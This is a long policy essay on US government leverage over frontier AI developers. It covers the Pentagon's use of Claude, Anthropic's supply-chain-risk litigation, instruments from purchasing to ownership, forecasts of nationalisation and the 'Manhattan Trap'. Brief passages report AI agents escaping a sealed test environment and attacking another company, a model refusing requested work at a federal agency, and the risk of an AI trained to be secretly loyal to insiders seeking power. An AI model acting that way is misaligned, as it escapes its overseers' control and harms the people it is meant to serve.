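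Truman stopped the atomic bombing in an afternoon by holding back a single bomb, but President Trump could not remove Claude from military use as quickly. Hours before the attack on Iran, he ordered federal agencies to stop using it. Central Command used it in the strikes without defying him, because agencies had six months to phase it out (The Soufan Center, 2026). They needed the time because Claude was so deeply embedded in the Pentagon's systems that removing it would take months. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, said the department had depended on a single AI vendor and could not simply switch on other models in classified systems.

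Trump's order is an imperfect test, because he wanted to drop one company, not stop using AI. Michael promised that the department would never again rely on a single model. With several suppliers, a future president could drop any one more quickly, but giving up AI altogether would be no easier.

A president could still stop the strikes, because an order to cease fire works as well as it did in 1945 as long as people launch the weapons. A president could probably also forbid weapons that choose their own targets, since officials have to review most of these before anyone may use them. Taking AI out of planning would be much harder. A cell of 20 people that does the work of 2,000 with AI cannot return to the old methods overnight. The president would also have trouble checking that everyone had stopped using it, because an analyst can use a model to summarise a file without leaving any trace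 in the order to attack.

### Many small decisions

The officials who investigated the Minab strike said it resulted from an accumulation of small decisions rather than one catastrophic decision. Historians who attribute the bombing of Hiroshima to momentum make a similar argument.

The use of AI in targeting has developed in much the same way. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to analyse images. Palantir later added language models, and each new version made targeting a little faster. On 9 March 2026, nine days after the Minab strike, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote that Maven would become a permanent programme with its own line in the budget. US forces had already used it to fight a war by then, so his memo confirmed a choice they had already made in practice.

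Senior leaders have openly decided that the armed forces should use AI, but they left its particular uses to thousands of subordinates. Hegseth announced in December 2025 that the department was "pushing all of our chips in" on AI, and in June 2026 Trump ordered the armed forces to adopt it faster (Weaver 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). In 1945, by contrast, senior officials spent weeks on the details of one particular use of the bomb and never discussed the general question of its use.

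The momentum behind AI may be easier to correct than the momentum behind the bomb, because armed forces use AI every day and can learn from their mistakes. Nagasaki was bombed only three days after Hiroshima, whereas Palantir had time to change Maven after Minab while the software stayed in service. But armed forces can learn only if someone finds out what went wrong and tells the people who can fix it. Hegseth's advisers have told Pentagon staff that they intend to hold back the Minab report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of finishing it.

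## How governments gain control over AI developers

The US armed forces rely on AI models that private companies own, so they can use the models only on terms those companies accept. The table lists ways the government can influence or override those terms, roughly in order of legal strength, from buying a company's product to owning the company.

| Instrument | Legal basis | Use so far | Main limit |
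|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing | Ordinary procurement law | Pentagon contracts with four developers, July 2025 | The developer can refuse |
| Testing and early access | Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | A voluntary scheme for evaluating frontier models | The developer can stay out |
| Export controls | The Commerce Department's export rules | Two Anthropic models, June 2026 | They cover access by foreigners |
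| Defense Production Act | A law of 1950 | Reporting rules for the largest models, 2023 to 2025 | Nobody knows whether it can override a developer's terms of use |
| Supply-chain designation | Two procurement statutes | Anthropic, March 2026 | It shuts a supplier out but cannot make it cooperate |
| Equity stake | An agreement with the company | About 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, August 2025 | It may bring little control |
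| Ownership | An act of Congress, with compensation | No frontier developer | Cost, and the courts |

### From purchasing to ownership

The US government is too small a customer to have much influence through its purchases alone. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* reports that by May 2026 the company's sales were running at more than $47 billion a year, so the contract would have brought in at most about 0.2 per cent of that each year. But the government can set conditions in its contracts. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI.

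President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework in which officials and companies evaluate frontier models together. The National Security Agency runs the tests, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Early access to the models lets the government learn what they can do, but the order gives it no power to stop a release.

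Ten days later the Commerce Department reportedly found such a power in its export rules. It told Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which the company had released three days earlier. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, presumably because it could not check each user's nationality. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. A rule about foreigners had kept a commercial AI model off the American market for 18 days, which gives developers a reason to treat the voluntary tests as not entirely optional.

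The Defense Production Act lets the president collect information about an industry and make companies fill government orders before others. In 2023, President Joe Biden used the information power in an executive order that made developers report on the training and safety tests of very large models. President Donald Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. The act's priority power clearly covers products a company already sells, but it is much less clear that the government could use the act to make a company retrain a model or sell it on terms the company rejects.

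The government got its stake in Intel for $8.9 billion, most of which it had already promised the company in grants. It took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. A similar share of a frontier developer would cost far more. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Investors valued it at more than $1 trillion, so a tenth of the company would cost over $100 billion.

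A president who seized an AI developer without authority from Congress would probably lose in court. Truman took over most of the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he needed such authority. Congress could authorize a seizure, but the government would still have to pay the shareholders, and the staff could resign.

### Two limits on Claude

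The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the best test so far of what these instruments can achieve. Most of what is known about it comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts.

The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a special version of Anthropic's model Claude, since March 2025. Anthropic allowed the Pentagon to use it for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but the terms of use prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits, because after delivery it could not see what the Pentagon asked the model, change the model or switch it off.

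In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on the GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare. He also argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible, so a promise to obey the law would not protect Americans' privacy.

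The Pentagon replied that the law and the president, not a supplier, should limit what the armed forces do. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to Trump's movement, put this argument well. It accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a company becoming part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

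Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, also worried that a commander under attack might not have time to call Anthropic for an exception to either limit. He said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed one. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

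### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said no supplier would hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

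As Lin later pointed out, these threats were hard to reconcile because one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential to national security. A government could need a product while distrusting its maker, but Hegseth would hardly have considered forcing the company to keep supplying the armed forces if he had seriously feared sabotage.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help with the six-month phase-out. Hegseth then announced the designation and added that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this ban would have cut the company off from Amazon and Google, which supply its computing power and also work for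 the Pentagon.

Michael did not finish the written justification, a four-page memorandum, until 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day. The memorandum called Anthropic hostile and warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during a war. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts

Hegseth had made two designations under separate statutes, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. Judge Lin in California blocked the first designation provisionally on 26 March and permanently on 27 August. The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the second, although it called the questions "novel and difficult" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, 2026). It upheld that designation on 25 September by two votes to one.

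| Question | California court, August | D.C. Circuit, September |
|---|---|---|
| Which law? | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Must the risk involve malice? | Yes | No |
| Could Anthropic interfere with Claude? | Not once the Pentagon had it | Yes, through training and new versions |
| Was this retaliation for speech? | Yes | No, the contract talks had failed |
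| Did Anthropic deserve a hearing first? | Yes | No, the matter was urgent |
| Result | Designation void | Designation stands |

The courts ruled differently partly because they applied statutes with different wording. The statute in the California case covers the risk that an adversary may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system, while the 2018 act, which the Washington court applied, covers the risk that anyone may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" one. The majority in Washington read "manipulate" as a neutral word, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the dissenting judge thought both laws required malice.

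The judges also drew opposite conclusions from similar evidence. The majority in Washington thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to work during an operation, partly because it had once refused to answer researchers' questions at a federal agency. Lin described a similar case at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic helped fix the problem, and nobody at the agency suspected sabotage.

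Lin is more convincing about motive. Hegseth announced the punishment before his staff had written down a reason, and the reason then changed. In March Michael warned that Anthropic could shut Claude off during an operation, though a week later he spoke only of the risk in new versions. The court in Washington was more convincing about the Pentagon's need for software it can count on. But that need justifies changing suppliers, which Lin said the Pentagon was always free to do. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the change.

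If being able to train and update a model is enough to make its developer a risk, then every AI developer is a risk. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, describes the 2018 act as rarely used, but officials now have a ruling that would help them use it against other suppliers. Seventeen former national security officials warned in a court filing of 20 October that no company could keep its safety commitments "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

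### Where the dispute stands

Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic has no legal effect because government lawyers backed away from it in court, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit* (2026). *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* records that the lawyers also accepted that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. The designation that survived lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it.

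Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. In the latest known step, the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Full courts seldom grant such requests, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks this court probably will, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

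The government has meanwhile kept working with the company it calls a risk. News reports cited in Lin's ruling said the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring. In September, Michael still insisted that the company was a supply-chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

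The financial damage is hard to measure. Anthropic told the California court that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, and the government offered no evidence against this. But the court suspended most of the measures within a month, and the publicity brought in customers. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US App Store the day after Trump's order.

### What the other developers did

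Hegseth was right when he told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers to choose from. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's order, and Google, SpaceX and others followed with classified agreements in May.

OpenAI says that it obtained much the same limits that Anthropic had asked for. In July it published principles stating that its contracts do not allow mass domestic surveillance, the directing of autonomous weapons or "high-stakes automated decisions". Amodei had told his staff in a leaked February memo that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater". Without the full contracts, outsiders cannot tell how these limits fit with a clause that allows any lawful use. The Pentagon may have objected less to the limits themselves than to letting a supplier decide what they meant.

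The episode shows how much leverage a single developer loses when it has competitors. Anthropic kept its two limits and control of its company, but the Pentagon still got a frontier model on other terms.

### The Genesis Mission, the Accord and the Force

The White House has compared its AI programmes to the Manhattan Project while leaving developers in private hands. In the November 2025 executive order that launched the Genesis Mission, Trump called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". He directed the Department of Energy, whose laboratories include several from the bomb project, to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI research. The next month the department signed agreements with two dozen organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The government provides the laboratories and data, and the companies keep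 their models. The Manhattan Project also relied on contractors, but they did not own what they made.

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. The Accord is voluntary, but the White House was considering making it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

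On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Trump said it would consult consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

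Its known work since then has been coordination. The Justice Department set up its own task force on 5 November to work with Clayton and protect American AI from foreign states and criminals, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force, presumably the Force, met the six signatories and agreed dates with them. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists these:

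- By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce how it will check that they do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and will aim to have an independent committee of its board review whether it is keeping to the Accord.

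The companies choose and pay the auditors, and no penalty for missing a date has been announced. So far the Force resembles Roosevelt's Uranium Committee of 1939 more than the Manhattan Project, because it brings important people together but directs none of the work. The Uranium Committee turned out to be the start of a takeover, though its members could not have known that.

### China's instruments

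The Chinese government can put more pressure on its developers than the American government can, and they have far less chance of resisting it in court. Several of its powers are set out in published laws and plans:

- Approval before launch. Under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion. The rules also require content to uphold "core socialist values". They exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public.
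- A duty to help. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. It gives a company no obvious way to insist on limits like Anthropic's.
- Small stakes with special rights. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained a seat on its board. This is the reverse of the Intel deal, in which the US government bought ten times the share and no seat.
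- Money and targets. The state finances chipmakers through a national fund, whose third round in 2024 raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). In its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target of over 70 per cent adoption for AI devices and agents by 2027.

There is no good public evidence that China has a single central project to build AGI. Its leading models come from competing companies such as Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund. Several of them publish their model weights, which would make little sense if the state were trying to keep the results for itself. *Full Stack* (2025), by Kyle Chan and colleagues at the RAND research institute, describes state support spread across the whole industry, from chips to applications. The targets in the "AI Plus" plan are likewise about using AI throughout the economy.

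A secret project could still exist. Few Americans knew about the Manhattan Project in 1944, and the public register would not reveal a secret AI project because unreleased models are exempt. But a project at the frontier would need many advanced chips and well-known researchers, and both would be hard to hide for long.

American officials now use similar tools against both Chinese and American developers. In *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence* (December 2026), the lawyers Howard and Lerman described new federal restrictions on DeepSeek as a sign that supply-chain powers are becoming more important. Congress wrote the older of the two statutes used against Anthropic to guard against foreign sabotage, so DeepSeek is much closer than Anthropic to the kind of company Congress was worried about.

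### What the scientists of 1945 lacked

The scientists who signed Szilard's petition owned nothing the government needed, and secrecy rules kept them from taking their case to the newspapers or Congress.

Anthropic had most of what the scientists who built the atomic bomb lacked. It owned its model, earned nearly all its revenue from customers other than the government, and could explain its case to the public. A judge read the government's internal memoranda and ruled against the government within six months.

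Anthropic has less bargaining power over a government that already has its model than this suggests. Claude Gov does not stop working when the company objects, just as the bomb did not depend on Szilard's consent once it was built. Anthropic can still withhold its next model, which matters more for AI than it did for the bomb because a model can fall behind its rivals within months. But withholding it gives Anthropic power only if no rival will sell the government something as good.

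Employees of AI companies have less power than the companies themselves, but they can speak more freely than the bomb's makers could. In late February 2026, hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their employers to refuse the two uses of AI that Anthropic had refused. They argued that the Pentagon was trying to turn the companies against each other. In March, more than 30 employees of the two companies, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, supported Anthropic in a court filing. In April, hundreds of Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to keep the company's AI out of classified work.

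Both companies signed agreements with the Pentagon anyway. Google's employees had more success in 2018, when their protests over Project Maven changed what Google did, but Palantir took over much of the work and the project continued. Companies have a reason to listen to their employees today, because those who resign can take valuable skills to a competitor. The government has much less reason to listen, as long as another developer is willing to sell to it.

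## Whether governments will take over the most advanced AI

The US government has so far bought frontier AI models, and when one developer refused its terms, others agreed to sell. It might want to direct development itself once AI becomes much more capable. People easily confuse whether it will do so with whether it should. Those who want a government project have a reason to call it inevitable, and those who dread one, to call it far-fetched.

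### Aschenbrenner's prediction and its rival

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher who took the Manhattan Project as his model, predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He reasoned that superintelligence would decide wars and that no start-up could protect it from foreign spies, so officials would not leave it in private hands once they believed it was coming. He imagined the government forming a joint venture with AI developers and cloud companies, similar to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing and Lockheed Martin, rather than seizing the companies.

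Aschenbrenner predicted "some form" of government project by the end of 2028, so it is too early to call him wrong. He was right that officials would start to take superintelligence seriously. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. But the developers still compete with one another and keep their own models. The Genesis Mission, the federal AI programme, might generously be counted as "some form" of project, though it looks nothing like the joint venture he described.

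Events in the summer of 2026 partly tested whether an alarming AI incident would lead the government to take over. Gibbons recounts that in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a sealed environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. A Foreign Affairs essay, carried in Russian by Minval Politika, mentions similar reports from Anthropic, Google and Meta and says that they caused alarm in Washington. The White House responded with a voluntary accord rather than a takeover, though a worse incident might have led to a much stronger response.

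In a rival prediction published in 2024, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke expected soft nationalisation, with the government adding controls as its worries grew. The events of 2026 fit this prediction better. Officials blocked foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, declared the company a supply-chain risk and demanded new contract terms, without buying a share in it.

Soft nationalisation is also easier to predict correctly, because almost any new rule can count as a step towards it. The United States has not moved very far towards it, since officials soon lifted the block on the models and the government does not yet decide much of what frontier developers build.

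Economic pressure might also reduce the number of developers without government help. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, accepts that rising training costs will leave fewer developers, but not necessarily just one. If sales of AGI bring in more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the market equally and both make a profit. Competition law also discourages a monopoly. Hadshar and Davidson expect the government to be heavily involved for security reasons, but think it could rely on contracts and partnerships.

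### What eleven forecasters thought in 2025

The most careful forecast comes from a workshop described in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, a 2025 report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy met online for three hours. The experts had worked for employers such as the Pentagon, the CIA, a national laboratory and the public-sector divisions of two AI companies.

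The organisers asked about "AIR-10" rather than AGI, which people define in too many ways. AIR-10 is an AI system that makes leading teams ten times faster at improving algorithms and designing new kinds of model. In principle, researchers could test for it by giving some teams one week with the system and others ten weeks without any recent AI, then asking judges to compare the results without knowing which team produced them.

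Participants had to imagine that somebody first develops AIR-10 in the United States by the end of 2035, and then estimate the chance that a government-led project builds it. As in the Institute's historical data, a project counted only if the government controlled both the development and the finished model. Their average estimate was 34 per cent, which they divided among five forms:

| Form of project | Chance | A reason for it | A reason against it |
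|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium of several laboratories | 14% | Officials would not have to pick a winner | Rival companies may work badly together |
| One private contractor | 9% | The company would gain money and perhaps legal protection | Congress would have to provide the money |
| Government laboratory | 4% | The government could ban private AGI research and hire the staff | Its laboratories are far behind in chips and talent |
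| Nationalisation of a company's project midway | 4% | A sudden disaster might call for quick action | Employees might resign in protest |
| Legal compulsion of a company | 3% | It would be a quick response to an adversary's breakthrough | Companies are already trying to build such a system |

The two forms in which the government clearly forces a company to give way add up to only 7 per cent. In most of the futures where participants expected a government-led project, private companies would join it more or less willingly. Citing the 34 per cent figure as the chance that the state will seize an AI company overstates that chance about fivefold.

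The participants were also very unsure. Each gave a range that they were 90 per cent confident would contain the estimate of an ideal forecaster with all the available information. On average, these ranges ran from 11 to 61 per cent. The policy experts' average estimate was 40 per cent, and the forecasters' was 28 per cent. The policy experts may have given higher estimates because they knew more about how the government works, or because they overrated the importance of institutions they had worked for.

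If the government did lead the project, participants thought there was a 46 per cent chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control it. National security would be the main reason for such a project, and the Pentagon has a large budget. But military control might exclude foreign researchers, on whom the leading developers depend, and the Department of Energy has more supercomputers. Multiplying the 46 per cent by the estimated chance that the government leads the project gives a chance of about 16 per cent that the military or an intelligence agency would run the project that first builds AIR-10.

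### Why discussion changed so little

Participants saw one another's reasons, studied the Institute's data on past technologies and then argued about them. Eight of the eleven raised their estimates because of the data, but most changes were small. Their average uncertainty range widened slightly, from 48.9 percentage points to 50.1.

The organisers also report that first estimates predicted final ones with an R² of 0.9, meaning that differences in the first estimates account for 90 per cent of the variation in the final ones. Participants who disagreed at the start therefore still disagreed at the end. The figure does not by itself show that people kept their views, because R² would be 1 if everyone had moved up by exactly ten points.

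The disagreement probably lasted because it was about things nobody could look up, such as who will win the 2028 and 2032 presidential elections, how soon AIR-10 will arrive, and whether officials will notice it in time. Historical data could help only people who already agreed about which past technologies resemble AI.

Other forecasts from the time were just as far apart. In a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, the government controls the leading developer's main training and release decisions by 2027. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 13 per cent chance that a "government project" would develop transformative AI. That is a different question, because it does not assume that the AI comes from the United States or arrives by 2035.

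### How 2026 should change the estimate

Several events have made a government-led project more likely. Three participants had thought nationalisation unlikely partly because of the political climate, which has since changed. In June, Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026) reported that Trump was open to partial public ownership of AI companies, an idea he shared with the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. OpenAI discussed giving the government a 5 per cent stake, and when Time later asked Trump about investing in OpenAI and Anthropic, he said "I might". Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) mocked Republicans for taking up a policy they would have called socialist under President Biden. A small stake would not meet the workshop's definition, but people who have accepted one may find a larger one less shocking.

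The Pentagon's threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic should also slightly raise the 3 per cent estimate for legal compulsion. Two participants had doubted that this administration would coordinate a large collaboration with industry, but the Genesis Mission and the accord weaken that objection.

Other events make a government project seem less likely. Three participants expected the government to acquire a powerful model after a company had built it, and the armed forces now routinely acquire models this way. A project has also become harder to pay for. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at about $30 billion in today's money, while investors in Stargate, a private data-centre venture, have promised between $100 billion and $500 billion. Anthropic alone has reportedly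 committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. Four participants thought AIR-10 might arrive before a slow-moving government could organise a project, and none has started since.

The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026, but the effect of this is harder to predict. Many of them want more control over AI, but their boldest proposals would stop advanced AI development rather than put it under government control. Heffernan's *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* describes a bill that would pause all AI systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules. It would also ban superintelligence permanently and make offending companies forfeit their assets. Neither chamber had held a hearing on the bill, and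 NBC News projected 54 Senate seats for the Democrats, well short of the 67 votes needed to override a veto by Trump.

A more modest law is more likely to pass. Before the election, senators from both parties were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of unsafe models and let companies challenge its decisions in court. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) also lists an AI Kill Switch Act, which has one sponsor from each party and would allow the homeland security secretary to order AI products shut down.

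A presidential power to halt training and a law requiring companies to hand over copies of their models could together meet the workshop's definition of a government-led project, though neither would alone. The United States could therefore end up with such a project through two ordinary-looking laws, without ever deciding to start a Manhattan Project.

In November, David Sacks, who was Trump's adviser on AI until March, was asked for the odds that only the government would be allowed to use AI tools. He said he did not think it would go that far, but he expected a federal department whose approval every frontier model would need. Sacks strongly opposes such a department and had a political reason to warn of one, but the arrangement he predicted is close to soft nationalisation.

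The 34 per cent estimate should probably stay about the same or fall by a few points. The government is clearly more likely than before to be able to stop a frontier model, but no more likely to lead the building of one.

### Security and haste

The usual case for a single project begins with security. If several companies have advanced AI, a thief needs to get past only one company's defences. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and could use the government's best security. Gibbons points out that the armed forces guard nuclear weapons against both theft and accidental launch, while AI companies make money by distributing their products as widely as possible. She argues that if the models are as dangerous as some experts claim, they should be protected as well as nuclear weapons are, though she is unsure they can be.

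But a single project would also be a more tempting target, and Hadshar and Davidson expect that foreign spies would attack it earlier and try harder. It might have more people and buildings to protect than the separate companies did. The government could instead require strong security from each company. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite the Army's guards and its limits on what each worker knew. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) argues that the Soviet Union could not have built its own bomb so quickly without an American programme to steal from. A central project would therefore probably do more to keep models away from terrorists and criminals than from China, which has the means and the motive for a serious attack.

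Supporters of a single project also want to slow the race between American companies, which gives each company a reason to release models before testing them properly. A single project would not face this pressure from domestic rivals.

Hadshar and Davidson reply that regulators could restrain several companies, and that competition has safety benefits. Companies examine their rivals' systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference. This reply depends on regulation that the United States does not yet have. They concede that good regulation is hard, and six companies' voluntary promises are a weak substitute for it. The argument from racing is therefore stronger now than it would be under a good licensing law.

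### Ackerman's call and the danger of concentrated power

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) makes the more radical case that the government should take the AI companies from the "oligarchs" who control them, without paying. He regards this as a question of sovereignty and proposes doing it through the Defense Production Act. He wrote the piece after readers mistook an earlier column for a call to bail the companies out. One of them pointed out that France had paid industry huge sums for its nationalisations in the 1980s.

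Ackerman's legal plan would almost certainly fail. The Defense Production Act does not let a president confiscate companies, and a lawful takeover would require the kind of payment to shareholders that he wants to avoid.

Gibbons's complaint about accountability is much stronger. The heads of a few companies make decisions that could harm millions of people, and nobody elected them. Gibbons notes that voters choose the president, that Congress can impeach him, and that officers can refuse an illegal order to launch nuclear weapons. AI executives answer only to investors. Truthdig's *The CEO and the Spy* similarly argues that leaving AI to private firms puts intelligence and defence matters beyond public oversight.

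Public ownership would give this power to whoever runs the government, however, and the checks on that person might then get weaker. Hadshar and Davidson give several reasons:

- With no competing developer, fewer outsiders would have the skill or the motive to expose abuses.
- The project could keep its best models for itself, because no rival would be selling something similar.
- A few insiders could more easily train an AI to be secretly loyal to them. In the worst case, they could use it to seize permanent power.

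Ackerman himself objects that AI is becoming embedded in the security state, yet nationalisation would probably put more of it there.

Designers of a central project could include some protections, such as letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, or forbidding the project to pay for political lobbying. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such rules would last. A government can repeal its own rules, so they constrain it less reliably than competitors constrain a company. American atomic history partly supports them, since the civilian commission created in 1946 lost custody of nearly all the bombs to the military within about a decade.

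Their best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good, though they stress how uncertain they are. The answer depends on how likely different disasters are. They put the risk of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control below 10 per cent, lower than many of their colleagues put it. Someone who thinks this risk is far greater than the risk of a dictatorship could accept most of their reasoning and still want one project, if it were more cautious than competing companies. They also believe that whether either arrangement is done well or badly matters more than the number of projects. For example, a central project might only train and test the basic models, and be required to share nearly all its progress with private firms.

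The government can also make companies accountable without owning them. Common Dreams calls for licences, independent tests before release and a legal power to halt dangerous work, and claims that none of these exist for frontier AI in the United States. That is nearly right, though officials found a way to halt two models in June. Kim mentions advocates of something between regulation and ownership, who want the government to help manage computing capacity, data infrastructure, and AI models used for purposes such as codebreaking and defence.

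Sacks objects that officials with the power to approve models would use it to censor opinions they dislike, and that superintelligence would make the censorship far more effective. His objection to vague powers is fair. But the administration he had worked for blocked Anthropic's models without a licensing law, and Anthropic says it received about 90 minutes' warning and no specific reasons. A law with published criteria and a right of appeal would probably restrain officials more than the current improvised approach does.

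### The Manhattan Trap

Many people support a central project mainly so that the United States will reach superintelligence before China. Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that such a race would defeat its own purpose, a problem they call the Manhattan Trap.

They start from what people who want to race already believe, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. If so, China could not safely wait for the United States to finish. It would have to race too, or attack the project first. Both countries would cut corners on safety and might lose control of what they built. If the American project succeeded, a few officials would have more power than a democracy can easily restrain. They also write in AI Frontiers that the nuclear arms race brought the United States closer to destruction than ever before, and that President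 Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis between one in three and even.

One reply is that China may not believe superintelligence is near or decisive, and so would have no reason to attack. That could be true, but Americans who make this reply must explain why they are so much surer than the Chinese government. Another reply, which Hadshar and Davidson take seriously, is that a large lead would let the United States slow down later and work on safety. Pooling American chips in one project could lengthen the lead, but China might then pool its own, and a government that had justified the project by the need to beat China would find it politically hard to pause.

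A third reply is that the United States cannot rely on China to hold back. Katzke and Futerman think that both countries would prefer joint restraint to a race if each could trust the other. This is more hopeful than the usual picture of an arms race, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. But to trust each other, both countries would need a way to check what the other was training, and software is far harder to inspect than uranium.

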